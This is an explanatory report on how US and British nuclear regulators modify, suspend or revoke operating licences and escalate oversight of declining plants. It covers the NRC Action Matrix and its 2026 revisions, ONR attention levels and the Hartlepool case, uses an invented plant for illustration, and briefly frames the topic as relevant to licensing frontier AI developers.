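# Why nuclear regulators rarely revoke operating licences, and what that means for licensing frontier AI developers

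## What does a nuclear operating licence allow and require?

A company needs a nuclear operating licence to run a reactor. A public regulator grants the licence after examining the plant and the company, attaches conditions to it, and sends inspectors to check that those conditions are met for as long as the licence lasts. The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Great Britain. Both can revoke a licence permanently, but when a company's safety practice gets worse, regulators usually choose milder measures, such as extra inspections, written commitments, binding orders, or a shutdown the company agrees to. A government that licensed frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would face the same choice, which nuclear regulators have been making for more than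 sixty years.

### Permission and responsibility

The company that holds the licence is called the operator, or the "licensee" in legal texts. The licence gives it the right to run the plant and makes it solely responsible for safety on the site.

American operators traditionally get their operating licence when construction ends. Under section 185 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (reproduced in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licence once it finds that the builders have finished the plant in line with the application and that the plant will run in line with the Act and NRC rules. A newer combined licence covers both construction and operation, with checks before operation starts.

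In Britain, a company must hold a licence earlier, before it pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). The licence names one company and one defined site, and it usually carries 36 standard conditions. Most of these set goals and leave the operator to work out how to meet them, but the conditions also let ONR require its approval for particular arrangements or its consent before the operator starts an activity.

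Regulators care so much about having one answerable company because nuclear fuel remains dangerous after a reactor shuts down. An invented plant, Marlow Bay, has one reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. If staff shut it down, the chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat as they decay. This heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full output at first, about 200 megawatts, and still more than 10 megawatts a day later. Pumps have to carry it away or the fuel will overheat and melt. Used fuel then needs years of cooling under water, and it needs guarding for much longer because it contains plutonium. A city can withdraw a restaurant's licence, lock the door and leave, but someone has to stay at Marlow Bay to cool and guard the fuel. That need shapes most of the law on ending a nuclear licence.

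### How a licence can change or end

The mildest step is to modify the licence. The NRC might cap Marlow Bay's power level or require more frequent tests of its pumps, and the plant would keep running under the new terms. Under section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act, the terms of every licence can be amended when Congress changes the Act or the NRC changes its rules. In Britain, ONR may vary or remove any licence condition at any time.

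Suspension is a temporary withdrawal of permission for some or all of the licensed activity. Under a suspension, Marlow Bay would stop generating electricity, or stop moving fuel, while its operator kept the licence and every duty under it. The provision on ending British licences contains no separate power to suspend, but ONR can get much the same effect by issuing directions and withholding consents under the licence conditions.

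In this report, revocation means the regulator's permanent withdrawal of a licence against the operator's will. Legal texts use the word more loosely, so a count based on them can include cases that don't fit this definition, especially in Britain. ONR revokes licences without punishing anyone when a site changes hands and when an operator has finished cleaning up a site. When a site changes hands, the new company can't take over the old licence, because Parliament made licences non-transferable in the 1965 statute, as *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations* records. The company applies for its own licence, and ONR grants it and revokes the old one at the same moment.

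A regulator can also decline to renew a licence. American reactor licences initially run for up to forty years, and operators may ask for extensions of twenty years at a time. If the NRC refused Marlow Bay's request, the right to run the reactor would lapse when the term ended. But the renewal review is a poor occasion for judging management, because it concentrates on how the equipment will age and happens only once in decades. British licences have no expiry date, so ONR does not have this option.

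A transfer puts a different company in charge, but largely the same people may go on running the plant. In the United States, an operator that wants to transfer control has to apply to the Commission, under a section headed *Inalienability of licenses* on govinfo. In Britain, where the new company needs a new licence, ONR expects it to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, and may ask it to shadow the old operator for a while before taking over.

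Finally, a British operator may surrender its licence unilaterally once it has stopped every activity that needs one. ONR strongly discourages this because it bypasses the checks that normally come before a site leaves the licensing system. Parliament has legislated to abolish the right, but the change was not yet in force in April 2026. An American operator that retires a reactor must instead keep its licence, without the right to run the reactor, until it has dismantled the plant and the NRC agrees to end the licence.

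### Grounds and hearings in the United States

The NRC's own rule on withdrawal is section 50.100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.100. Under the NRC's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*, the Commission may act on any of these grounds:

- a material false statement in the application, or in a later statement of fact that the NRC required;
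- conditions, however they come to light, that would justify refusing the licence if the company were applying for the first time (with a few listed exceptions);
- failure to build or operate the plant in accordance with the licence;
- violation of the Act, the regulations, the licence or an order of the Commission.

The NRC's rule gives one list of grounds for modifying, suspending or revoking a licence. Its statutory basis, section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, uses very similar words but covers only revocation. Because the rule sets no higher bar for revocation, the missed pump test that would justify a modest change to Marlow Bay's licence would, on the text alone, also justify revoking it. The rule says that the NRC "may" take these measures, which leaves the decision to its discretion. A shortage of legal grounds can therefore hardly explain why revocation is rare in the United States.

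The NRC has shown no sign of wanting to narrow the grounds for revoking a licence. Its new Part 53, a separate set of rules for reactor licences, repeats them almost word for word (CustomsMobile, *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses and approvals for cause*). In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten main changes, including new rules on decommissioning and on how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants, but none concerns revocation.

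The procedure for revoking a licence constrains the Commission more than the grounds for revocation do. Section 186 requires it to follow section 558(c) of Title 5, a provision of general administrative law on withdrawing licences. Both that provision and the NRC's rule for companies that hold nuclear material, in FindLaw's *Modification and revocation of licenses*, require the agency to tell the company in writing what is wrong before it opens proceedings, and to give it a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The agency may skip this step where the company acted wilfully or where public health, interest or safety requires it.

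The next step is the hearing. Under section 189 of the Act, the Commission must grant one on request to any person whose interest may be affected by a proceeding to grant, amend, suspend or revoke a licence. The operator of Marlow Bay clearly qualifies. A neighbour might too, and could ask to join the case on either side. According to the Enforcement Manual (NRC, 2019), a single part of the NRC's procedural rules governs orders that impose new requirements, orders that modify, suspend or revoke licences, and fines.

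The NRC has recently set timetables for many kinds of dispute, but not for contested revocations. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a rule for cases that the agency opens from 3 December 2026 sorts hearings into three tracks, and the NRC expects a dispute over a licence renewal to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months. The tracks exclude licence transfers and enforcement cases, including revocations, so an operator fighting revocation could presumably expect a slower process than one seeking a renewal.

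Under section 186, once the Commission revokes a licence, it may immediately retake possession of the operator's special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. If it finds a case of extreme importance to national defence or public safety, it may recover the material, or enter the plant and operate it, before going through the usual procedures, but it must pay for the use of the plant. A neighbouring section lets it keep a plant running after revocation where the public needs the output. The NRC has a similar power over fuel in separate storage sites, as FindLaw's *Modification, revocation, and suspension of license* shows. The Commission doesn't have to use any of these powers. If it revoked Marlow Bay's licence and left the fuel in the pool, somebody would still have to run the pumps, and section 186 contains no rule on who that should be.

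### Revocation and responsibility in Britain

The British power to revoke is broader on paper. Section 5 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, in its current form *Revocation and surrender of licences* (2020), allows the regulator to revoke a site licence "at any time" and lists no grounds. The regulator must first consult the environmental regulator for that part of the country, but the section gives the operator no hearing. ONR mentions judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, as a remedy for companies whose applications it has refused. An operator facing revocation could probably seek it too, but it is a much narrower protection than an American hearing on the facts.

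Parliament settled the question that section 186 leaves open by giving each British operator a "period of responsibility", which usually starts when ONR grants the licence. It ends only when ONR gives written notice that nothing on the site poses any danger from ionising radiation, when a new licence for the site takes effect, or in certain cases when the Crown takes the site over. Revoking or surrendering the licence does not end it. If ONR revoked Marlow Bay's licence and no new operator took over, the old company would still be responsible for the fuel. ONR could direct it to take steps to prevent injury or damage from radiation, and breaching a direction is a crime that carries up to two years in prison in England, Wales and Scotland. People who suffer harm can bring claims for up to thirty years after the event that caused it.

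If ONR revokes a licence, the company remains responsible, but the 36 licence conditions no longer apply and ONR would have to replace them with directions. ONR's internal procedure, *The Delicensing Process for Existing Licensed Nuclear Sites* (2022), advises staff that they are unlikely to be able to reimpose all the conditions through directions, which can deal only with radiation and not with ordinary workplace safety. The 2026 guide describes control by direction as reduced and less flexible, and ONR discourages removing a licence before the period of responsibility ends unless there is a good reason. The 2022 procedure's template for revoking a licence declares in its second paragraph that the danger from radiation has ceased, so an inspector could not use it as written to revoke the licence of a failing operator with fuel still in its pool.

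### What decline looks like

An accident happens on a particular date, usually has a cause that investigators can find, and can occur even at a well-run plant. Decline happens when an operator looks after its plant less and less well over months or years, and it may go on for a long time without an accident. A declining operator is one whose safety performance is getting worse while its licence remains valid.

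Suppose that three years ago Marlow Bay had 400 overdue maintenance jobs and that it now has 1,100. None is urgent on its own. One cooling pump has failed three times, and each time the crew has replaced the same seal and restarted it. After the second failure, an engineer worked out that a misaligned shaft was wearing the seal away and recorded this in the plant's log of known problems. A manager closed the entry without ordering the repair. A technician who complained about that was moved to permanent night shifts, and his colleagues have reported fewer faults since. The drop in reports is the worst of these four problems, because when people are afraid to report faults, the plant's own statistics seem to show that it is improving.

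The legal grounds for revocation are poorly suited to an operator in decline. Marlow Bay has very likely broken its licence several times, so an American regulator could open a case tomorrow. But the regulator would normally have to give notice first, and the operator would then straighten the shaft, leaving little basis for a case about it. The managers who ignored the log would still be there. The ground closest to describing decline covers conditions that would justify refusing a new applicant. To use it, the NRC would have to argue that nobody would license this company today and defend that judgement in a hearing, where a missed test is far easier to prove than a bad habit. Inspectors therefore need a way to add up small failures long before anyone mentions revocation. The NRC uses the Action Matrix, a table that sorts reactors by their inspection results and performance data and sets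 the response to each. Escalated oversight is any response above routine inspection that leaves the licence in force.

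## How does the US regulator step up oversight of a declining plant?

The further right a reactor sits in the Action Matrix, the more inspection it gets and the more senior the officials its managers answer to. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which staff call manual chapter 0305, contains the table and the rules for using it. The NRC reissued the chapter on 14 May 2026 with easier terms for operators that collect white findings. An operator can normally keep running its plant in Columns 1 to 4 but loses that permission in Column 5, the only column where the NRC mentions revoking a licence.

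### What counts towards a column

A plant's column depends on its performance indicators and findings. The indicators are figures that the operator reports every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. Findings come mostly from inspection. At least two resident inspectors work at each site all year, and teams of specialists visit from the NRC's regional offices. Together they carry out the baseline programme, the inspections that every plant receives however well it performs. The NRC estimates how much risk each deficiency added and grades it green (very low), white (low), yellow (moderate) or red (high). The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2023), an earlier edition of the same chapter, used stronger labels for two of these grades, with white meaning low to moderate and yellow meaning substantial.

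Each indicator and finding belongs to one of seven "cornerstones" of safety. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) groups the cornerstones into three areas: four for reactor safety, two for radiation and one for security. The mitigating systems cornerstone, for example, covers equipment that has to work in an accident, such as emergency cooling pumps. The NRC introduced this scheme in 2000 because people regarded its previous method of grading operators as inconsistent and highly subjective.

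A finding counts against a plant from the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it until a follow-up inspection satisfies them that the operator has dealt with the problem. If a bad performance indicator improves before that inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour and keeps the plant at the same level of oversight.

### Columns 1 to 3: more inspection and nothing else

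A reactor is in Column 1 when all its indicators and findings are green. Since May it can also stay there with white findings, provided the operator discovered them itself. The operator fixes problems through its corrective action programme, in which staff log faults and track repairs, and the NRC carries out only its baseline inspections.

White findings or indicators from any other source put the reactor in Column 2. Inspectors then follow procedure 95001 and review the operator's analysis of what went wrong and its plan to fix it. A branch chief or division director from the regional office discusses the problem with the operator, which can be done by conference call. Once the inspectors are satisfied, the reactor returns to Column 1.

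One yellow input puts the reactor in Column 3. Under procedure 95002, inspectors still review the operator's analysis, but they also judge for themselves how far the problem extends through the plant. They look at safety culture too, the shared attitudes and habits that decide whether people at a plant put safety first. If poor culture contributed to the problem and the operator failed to notice, the NRC may ask it to commission an independent assessment. The administrator of the NRC's regional office, or a deputy, meets the operator in public. If the reactor stays in Column 3 for three years, the NRC may invite the operator to explain itself to the commissioners, who head the agency. In June 2025, NRC staff reported in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that only two plants had moved into Column 3 since 2016.

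### Column 4 and the confirmatory action letter

Several yellow inputs, or a single red one, put a reactor in Column 4. Inspectors then use procedure 95003 to examine the operator's failures as a whole. The NRC expects the operator to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture, and inspectors must either make their own assessment or check the outsiders' work closely enough to rely on it. Inspectors may start before the operator has finished analysing its problems, so that officials can decide early whether the plant should keep running. The Executive Director for Operations, who heads the NRC's staff, or a deputy holds a public meeting with the operator. The operator also meets the commissioners, normally within six months.

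Every quarter, officials must consider whether to go further, for instance by declaring the operator's performance unacceptable or moving the plant into a separate process for shut reactors. They have to record the decision, but they don't have to escalate. The only regulatory action the NRC must take in Column 4 is to send a confirmatory action letter, which records what the operator has agreed to do.

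The letter lists the actions that the operator must complete, and the inspectors must verify, before the plant can leave Column 4. Much of the list comes from the operator's own improvement plan. Until the operator has met those terms, the plant stays in Column 4 even if the inspectors have closed every finding that put it there. In the chapter, the NRC tells its staff that real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. For up to two years after a plant leaves Column 4, the region may keep senior managers involved and spend up to 200 extra hours inspecting it.

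### Letters and orders

A confirmatory action letter is not an order, so breaking a promise in it is not in itself a violation that the NRC can fine. The letter still works because the plant can't leave Column 4 without meeting its terms, and because the operator knows that an order could follow.

The NRC has several stronger tools for a plant in Column 4. A demand for information requires the operator to answer questions in writing and under oath, so that the NRC can decide whether to issue an order. The NRC can also ask similar questions in what staff call a 50.54(f) letter, named after the regulation that lets it require answers in order to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Neither changes anything at the plant, but a material false statement in a required answer is a ground for revocation, so managers have good reason to answer carefully.

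A confirmatory order makes the operator's commitments legally binding. The operator first agrees to the terms, sometimes after mediation, and usually gives up its own right to a hearing. The NRC thus avoids the contested proceeding that the operator could otherwise demand. If the operator won't agree, the NRC can still issue an order, even one that shuts the plant, but the operator can then fight it at a hearing.

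### Column 5

No count of yellow or red findings leads to Column 5. The NRC puts a plant there when it no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect public health and safety. It gives three examples:

- several serious violations of the licence, the regulations or NRC orders;
- loss of confidence that the operator can keep the plant within its design;
- a pattern of managers failing to deal with significant concerns, so that the same problems return.

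The last example could describe Marlow Bay if the closed log entry about the misaligned shaft turned out to be one of many. The NRC expects a plant to go through Column 4 and procedure 95003 first, but doesn't require it.

The operator may not run the plant while it is in Column 5, and the NRC issues a shutdown order. The table lists an order to "modify, suspend, or revoke license", but the chapter gives no test for choosing between the three. The steps it prescribes are all aimed at restarting the plant: another outside assessment of safety culture, a meeting with the Executive Director or a deputy, and a meeting with the commissioners about what must happen before the reactor restarts. It sets out no procedure for inspectors who want to recommend revocation. The chapter doesn't limit the Commission's powers under the Atomic Energy Act, so the obstacle to revocation is the NRC's practice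 rather than the law.

### The process for plants shut for poor performance

Another chapter of the manual, 0350, sets out the steps for returning a plant to operation. The NRC uses it only when four conditions hold: the plant is in Column 4 or 5 or has had a significant event; it has shut down, or the operator has promised to shut it down; a regulatory hold, such as an order, is in force; and NRC managers decide that the process is warranted.

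In chapter 0305 the NRC illustrates the choice with five imaginary plants in Column 4:

| Plant | What happens | Who oversees it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps running under a confirmatory action letter | Ordinary Action Matrix oversight |
| B | Operator shuts it voluntarily and receives a confirmatory action letter | Ordinary Action Matrix oversight |
| C | Operator shuts it voluntarily, receives a letter and meets the conditions for the 0350 process | 0350 process, without a judgement that performance is unacceptable |
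| D | Operator shuts it voluntarily, then the NRC judges its performance unacceptable and issues a shutdown order | 0350 process |
| E | NRC orders it to shut while it is running | 0350 process |

Only Plant E shuts down because of an order. The operators of Plants B, C and D shut the reactors themselves, and Plant D receives its order after it has shut down. Plant C's case suggests that a letter can be enough to keep a plant shut without an order, since the table allows the NRC to use either one to require its approval for restart.

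A panel of NRC officials takes over from the ordinary assessment process. It works from a restart checklist of problems that must be fixed, and inspectors carry out special inspections against that list. If the plant is not already in Column 5, NRC managers review every quarter whether it belongs there. When the operator has met the conditions, the regional administrator approves the restart in a letter, giving the reasons and how long the panel will stay involved. If the NRC had issued orders, the commissioners or the Executive Director may also have to approve. Extra oversight can then continue for up to two years, as it can after Column 4.

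### Marlow Bay under the old rules and the new

Suppose that inspectors issue three white findings at Marlow Bay, all in the mitigating systems cornerstone. One concerns the pump with the worn seal, another an emergency generator that failed to start, and the third a valve that a crew left shut after maintenance. Some months later they issue a yellow finding, and later a second. The operator is slow to respond, so all five findings stay open.

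| Open findings at Marlow Bay | 2023 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three white, in one cornerstone | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| Three white and one yellow | Column 3, or Column 4 if the yellow is in another cornerstone | Column 3 |
| Three white and two yellow | Column 4 | Column 4 |

Under the 2023 rules, three white inputs open together in one cornerstone made it a "degraded cornerstone", which was enough for Column 3. Three spread across one of the broader areas were also enough. A yellow in a second cornerstone would have given Marlow Bay two degraded cornerstones at once and put it in Column 4. Under the 2026 rules, white findings never add up to Column 3. If the operator had found all three white deficiencies itself, Marlow Bay would still be in Column 1.

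The loss at the first stage matters for a plant like Marlow Bay, whose culture caused its three failures. In Column 2, inspectors check whether the operator has understood the failures. In Column 3, they would also have asked whether the plant's culture had caused them. The staff acknowledged this drawback in their 2025 paper and suggested a separate inspection of the work environment as a partial substitute.

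The 2026 entry test for Column 4 also drops one route into the column, a change that has had less attention. The staff had told the commissioners that the Column 4 criteria would stay the same. Under the 2023 rules, a cornerstone that stayed degraded for more than five quarters in a row, with a yellow and a white open together, counted as "repetitive" and moved the plant to Column 4. Marlow Bay would therefore have reached Column 4 through delay alone, without a second yellow. The new edition still contains an instruction for regional staff to send a Column 4 letter when such a problem enters its sixth quarter, but it no longer defines the problem. It is hard to tell which text a regional office would follow.

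The case of the technician whom managers moved to night shifts wouldn't affect the plant's column under either set of rules. The NRC tracks such matters as "cross-cutting" themes, meaning weaknesses in how people work, in how the operator finds and fixes problems, or in whether staff feel free to raise concerns. It takes twenty findings in a year to make a theme about human performance, and twelve to make one about finding and fixing problems. A theme about raising concerns can start from a single finding if it affected more than one person. If a theme persists through several assessments, the NRC opens a formal issue and may ask for a meeting or a culture assessment. Eventually a senior official may go to the company's board, but none of these steps changes the plant's column.

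The NRC has opened only two such issues since 2015, so themes, the earliest warning, have the weakest consequences. Yet plants that reached the threshold for a theme were at least twice as likely as others to move out of Column 1 within a year, according to an NRC review cited in the 2025 paper.

### The January 2026 decision on white findings

The changes began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to look for efficiencies in its inspections. In an executive order of May 2025, the President told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. NRC staff sent the commissioners the proposal on white findings in June 2025 (SECY-25-0045), and the commissioners approved it on 26 January 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

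The staff argued that a white finding represents low to moderate risk, and that each one should receive the inspection it merits without pushing the plant into a higher column. Procedure 95001 already allows for more effort when a plant has several white findings. No plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating white findings since 2015. One drawback the staff listed was that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 longer than it should. In that case, they wrote, the NRC could depart from the table, which it may do in rare cases with the Executive Director's approval.

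The commissioners were divided. Crowell rejected the change to white findings and drew the opposite conclusion from the same record, arguing that if no plant had collected enough white findings since 2015, the rule might be working (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*). Marzano called the change premature (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*). He supported no longer counting white findings discovered by the operator, but reasoned that a plant that still accumulated three would then be more worrying than before, so the old threshold might turn out to be right.

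Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, voted for the change. Nieh, who has since become chairman, wrote that the oversight process "was not designed to be a predictive program", and that he trusted resident inspectors to notice decline and tell the operator's managers. The underlying disagreement is whether the table should measure only present risk or also catch a declining operator early. There is little reason to add up three white findings, each a modest risk, if the table only measures present risk, but their accumulation matters if it should also detect decline. The NRC's own documents give some support to the second purpose. According to chapter 0305, the Commission asked for quicker assessments when the NRC was designing the scheme so that staff could identify declining performance early.

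No plant has triggered the rule since 2015, but both sides read too much into this. It doesn't show whether the rule deterred operators or was irrelevant to them. It does weaken the staff's claim that the change frees inspectors for other work, because the rule led to no Column 3 inspections in that time. Nieh also relies on resident inspectors, which works only if there are enough of them. The NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, although this was an improvement on earlier years.

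### The March 2026 cut in inspection

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a larger change, proposed in SECY-26-0014. Under this second decision, set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), inspectors do less baseline inspection and record fewer minor problems.

The NRC staff estimated that direct inspection hours would fall by 38 per cent, counting changes already under way. Sources differ on whether that figure includes savings from security inspections. The NRC's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, includes them. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* describes a cut of about 38 per cent in safety inspection and a separate 50 per cent cut in security inspection. The baseline at a typical site with two reactors had been 2,012 hours a year, so a 38 per cent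 cut would leave about 1,250.

The approved cut may be somewhat deeper than the staff estimated. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners made it every three years, which saves roughly another 117 hours a year. They also kept the team inspection of how operators find and fix problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish, to be held every three years with two inspectors instead of four. That restores about 35 hours a year, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy. On these rough figures, the cut is about 42 per cent.

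The NRC's main reason is that plants have become safer. Over 25 years the yearly number of accident precursors, events that could have led to serious damage if more had gone wrong, has fallen by about 60 per cent. Since 2020 reactors have had roughly half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the scheme's first five years. The average yearly number of findings above green has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before.

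These are good reasons to think the plants carry less risk, but they are weaker evidence of how well operators manage them. The staff attribute much of the fall in serious findings to modifications that make any given equipment failure less dangerous. If Marlow Bay installed a spare cooling pump, the same neglected seal might get a green finding instead of a white one, even though its managers had not changed how they handle repairs. The fleet average also gives little information about a single plant that is getting worse.

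Of the 84 serious findings (those rated above green) between 2015 and 2024, 65 per cent came to light when a fault became obvious, or through follow-up of events and resident inspectors' sampling. That supports relying less on scheduled team visits. But the other 35 per cent came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, and the NRC now cites strong practice in those programmes as grounds for inspecting them less.

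*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* records his vote for the package, with several reservations. He called the staff's account of a roughly constant programme misleading, because baseline inspection hours had peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. He opposed abolishing the problem-resolution inspection, even though it had produced no white findings in ten years, because its purpose was to check that operators catch their own faults. He also wanted a thorough review before any further cuts to engineering inspections, including any move away from yearly visits, but the commissioners chose to hold them every three years.

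Crowell also cited the 2002 discovery of a corroded reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as proof that individual operators can fail in a mature industry. He recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident concluded that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. Under the March decision, the staff must prepare inspectors for licensing work as the agency shifts resources to it.

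The staff must review the new engineering inspections after 24 months and assess the combined effect of all the changes, and they may restore inspections if they see a significant decline in safety. But a decline will be harder to see in the figures. Inspectors used to write up many small problems as green findings, and under the new screening rules more of these will appear only in the operator's own log. A fall in recorded findings will then reflect the new rules as well as any improvement at the plants. The May edition keeps the old thresholds for cross-cutting themes, twenty findings and twelve, although the commissioners had asked in January for another look at them. Unless the staff lower them, an operator like Marlow Bay's could decline further than before without reaching one.

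## How do regulators outside the United States place an operator under closer supervision?

Inspectors at Britain's regulator, ONR, judge once a year how much attention each site needs and assign it to routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention. They have no formula for turning inspection results into one of these levels. Unlike the columns of the American Action Matrix, none of the levels requires a particular inspection or withdraws permission to run a plant.

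### The three attention levels

ONR reissued its rules for the levels in August 2026 as the *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels*, which numbers them from 3 (routine) to 1 (significantly enhanced). A site can have separate levels for the subjects ONR regulates, such as nuclear safety, workplace health and safety, and security. The same company may therefore be in routine attention for safety and significantly enhanced attention for cyber security.

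For nuclear safety, a site qualifies for routine attention if its operator manages the risks well, has not faced repeated formal enforcement, and keeps an adequate, up-to-date safety case, the written argument that the plant is safe. Repeated enforcement or long-standing safety problems can move it to enhanced attention. For significantly enhanced attention, inspectors look for these and for a sustained failure to fix known problems despite closer supervision. In workplace safety, they also consider whether leaders have repeatedly failed to deal with poor performance.

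A raised attention level is weaker evidence of decline than it looks, because ONR can raise a site's level for reasons unrelated to bad management. The site's work may be becoming more hazardous, it may raise hard technical questions that need specialists, or ONR may want a hazard removed sooner. At Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England, ONR keeps an old fuel pond, two waste silos and the facilities for special nuclear materials in significantly enhanced attention to press for a faster clean-up, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

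Journalists often misread ONR's attention levels. The BBC's *What is happening at Hartlepool Power Station?* describes level 3 as the lowest level of risk, but the levels measure how much attention a site needs, and risk is only one reason a site may need it. When ONR moved the Hartlepool plant to its top level in March 2026, *Hartlepool Nuclear Power plant comes under special measures* (Wilkinson and Kumar, 2026) reported the decision accurately, but its headline was misleading. The British public knows "special measures" from failing schools and hospitals, where the people in charge can lose their jobs, whereas an attention level gives ONR no power to replace anyone.

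### How ONR chooses a level

The annual exercise starts in October and finishes in March. The nominated site inspector, who leads ONR's work at a site, usually drafts the level with colleagues responsible for security and other subjects. For nuclear safety they judge the operator under three headings:

- safety performance, which includes the operator's compliance record, the incidents on site and whether it has delivered the improvements it agreed to;
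- control of hazards and risks, which includes the safety case and emergency preparedness;
- safety leadership and culture, which includes how managers take decisions, whether the organisation learns, and whether its own checkers challenge it.

The inspectors rate each indicator and briefly describe the evidence for it. They then form an overall judgement without adding up scores, and ONR expects them to use their "tacit knowledge" of the site. Their managers check the drafts for consistency, and a director has to approve any level above routine. In February, ONR's senior regulators compare the whole list. Inspectors tell the operators the outcome in March, and ONR publishes the levels in the Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report. It can also change a level during the year.

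At the invented Marlow Bay plant, a British inspector could consider the maintenance backlog, the closed log entry and the technician's move to night shifts in one assessment. In the United States, however, the plant's column would not reflect how the technician was treated.

However, ONR inspects only samples of an operator's work, and inspectors who have gathered no evidence on an indicator may rate it routine. Inspectors could rate Marlow Bay's culture indicators routine, for example, if none of them had talked to its night shift.

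### What a raised level changes

ONR's stated aim is to return the site to routine. Before approving a raised level, the director must confirm that the planned approach will achieve this "over an acceptable timeframe". If the site is still at the same level a year later, the director checks whether it is making progress and, if it isn't, whether the approach is still right, but the framework doesn't require a stronger response.

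The usual tool is an improvement plan, which the operator writes and ONR oversees. Inspectors can record the most important shortfalls as formal "regulatory issues" so that senior officials see whether the operator is fixing them. They can also rearrange their regular meetings with the operator and ask its internal safety checkers or workers' safety representatives to help confirm progress.

Raising a site's attention level can also reduce the effort that ONR spends on it. The framework allows for extra inspection or for a change of approach that uses fewer resources, and it suggests altering inspection plans so that they don't distract the operator from improving. In the United States, a plant that moves to a higher column always gets more inspection. An EDF spokesperson quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *EDF Under Scrutiny Over Cybersecurity Record* correctly said that enhanced attention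 is not enforcement action, but also described it as a decision to deploy more resources, which is usually but not always true.

A site's supervision level works by persuasion, since ONR's framework sets no penalty for missing a milestone in an improvement plan. To compel an operator, ONR uses separate legal powers, which it can use at any level. It can enforce the licence conditions, withhold consents, or serve an improvement notice, a binding document that requires the operator to correct a stated failing by a deadline. The nearest American equivalent to an improvement plan is the confirmatory action letter, which has more force because a plant can't leave Column 4 without meeting the letter's terms.

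### Hartlepool, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) moved EDF's Hartlepool plant, in north-east England, from routine to enhanced attention for safety. ONR's *Nuclear site moved into enhanced regulatory attention* (2025) lists the reasons as workplace health and safety, the number of incidents and the production of safety cases. EDF then agreed areas for improvement with ONR and drew up a plan.

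The plan soon fell behind. Both reactors stood idle for just under a year, EDF later told a local community committee. ONR reported that the outage had slowed the improvement work while the number of reportable events and other important indicators got worse. By August 2025 it had served an improvement notice on EDF after a steam release damaged a worker's hearing (Pashby, 2026, *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*). That November, two technicians went to hospital as a precaution after they disconnected a joint on a pressurised hydraulic system and oil escaped. ONR found that EDF had not given them the information they needed to work safely. In January 2026 it announced a further notice, giving EDF until 17 April to comply (ONR, 2026).

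Inspectors examined the station in December 2025, after the outage. According to ONR's *Hartlepool inspection ID 54212* (2026), they rated its management systems red, the worst result in the inspection, and its incident handling, supervision of operations and maintenance amber. They rated its compliance with general workplace safety law green, although workplace safety was one of the reasons for the closer supervision.

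ONR moved Hartlepool to significantly enhanced attention on 24 March 2026. It told EDF by letter and summoned the station's senior managers to a "holding to account" meeting. It also suspended the formal safety inspections planned until July so that the station could concentrate on its improvement plan and on returning to service. At the same time, the site inspector spent more time there and a second experienced inspector joined. They sat in on meetings and watched how managers made decisions and worked on the plant. These details come from ONR's report to local residents (ONR, 2026). ONR's site inspectors attended on 21 days in the first three months of the year, far fewer than the resident inspectors at an American plant.

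ONR also stopped grading some of its inspections. Specialists who examined the seawater cooling systems found no major shortfall but gave no rating, so that the station could put its improvement work first. But ONR rated the station's emergency arrangements amber and said it would decide what enforcement action to take. In a later inspection, recorded in ONR's *Hartlepool inspection ID 54739* (2026), an inspector found that behaviour and culture had eroded standards among people leaving the radiation-controlled area. The inspector raised no formal issue, because the station had acted promptly and its plan already covered the problem, and gave no rating because ratings would "only distract the station".

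Throughout, ONR maintained that the plant was safe to run. In ONR's *Nuclear site moved into significantly-enhanced regulatory attention* (2026), the raised level represents "the additional effort required for ONR to gain such confidence". The incident record partly supports ONR's view. EDF reported 36 incidents between January 2025 and May 2026, and Pashby found that 35 were rated "without safety significance". However, the Chief Nuclear Inspector's report of 8 October 2026, quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), describes a consistent rise in events, most of them about workplace safety. Some harmed workers, and others could have done serious harm. Hartlepool was still in significantly enhanced attention.

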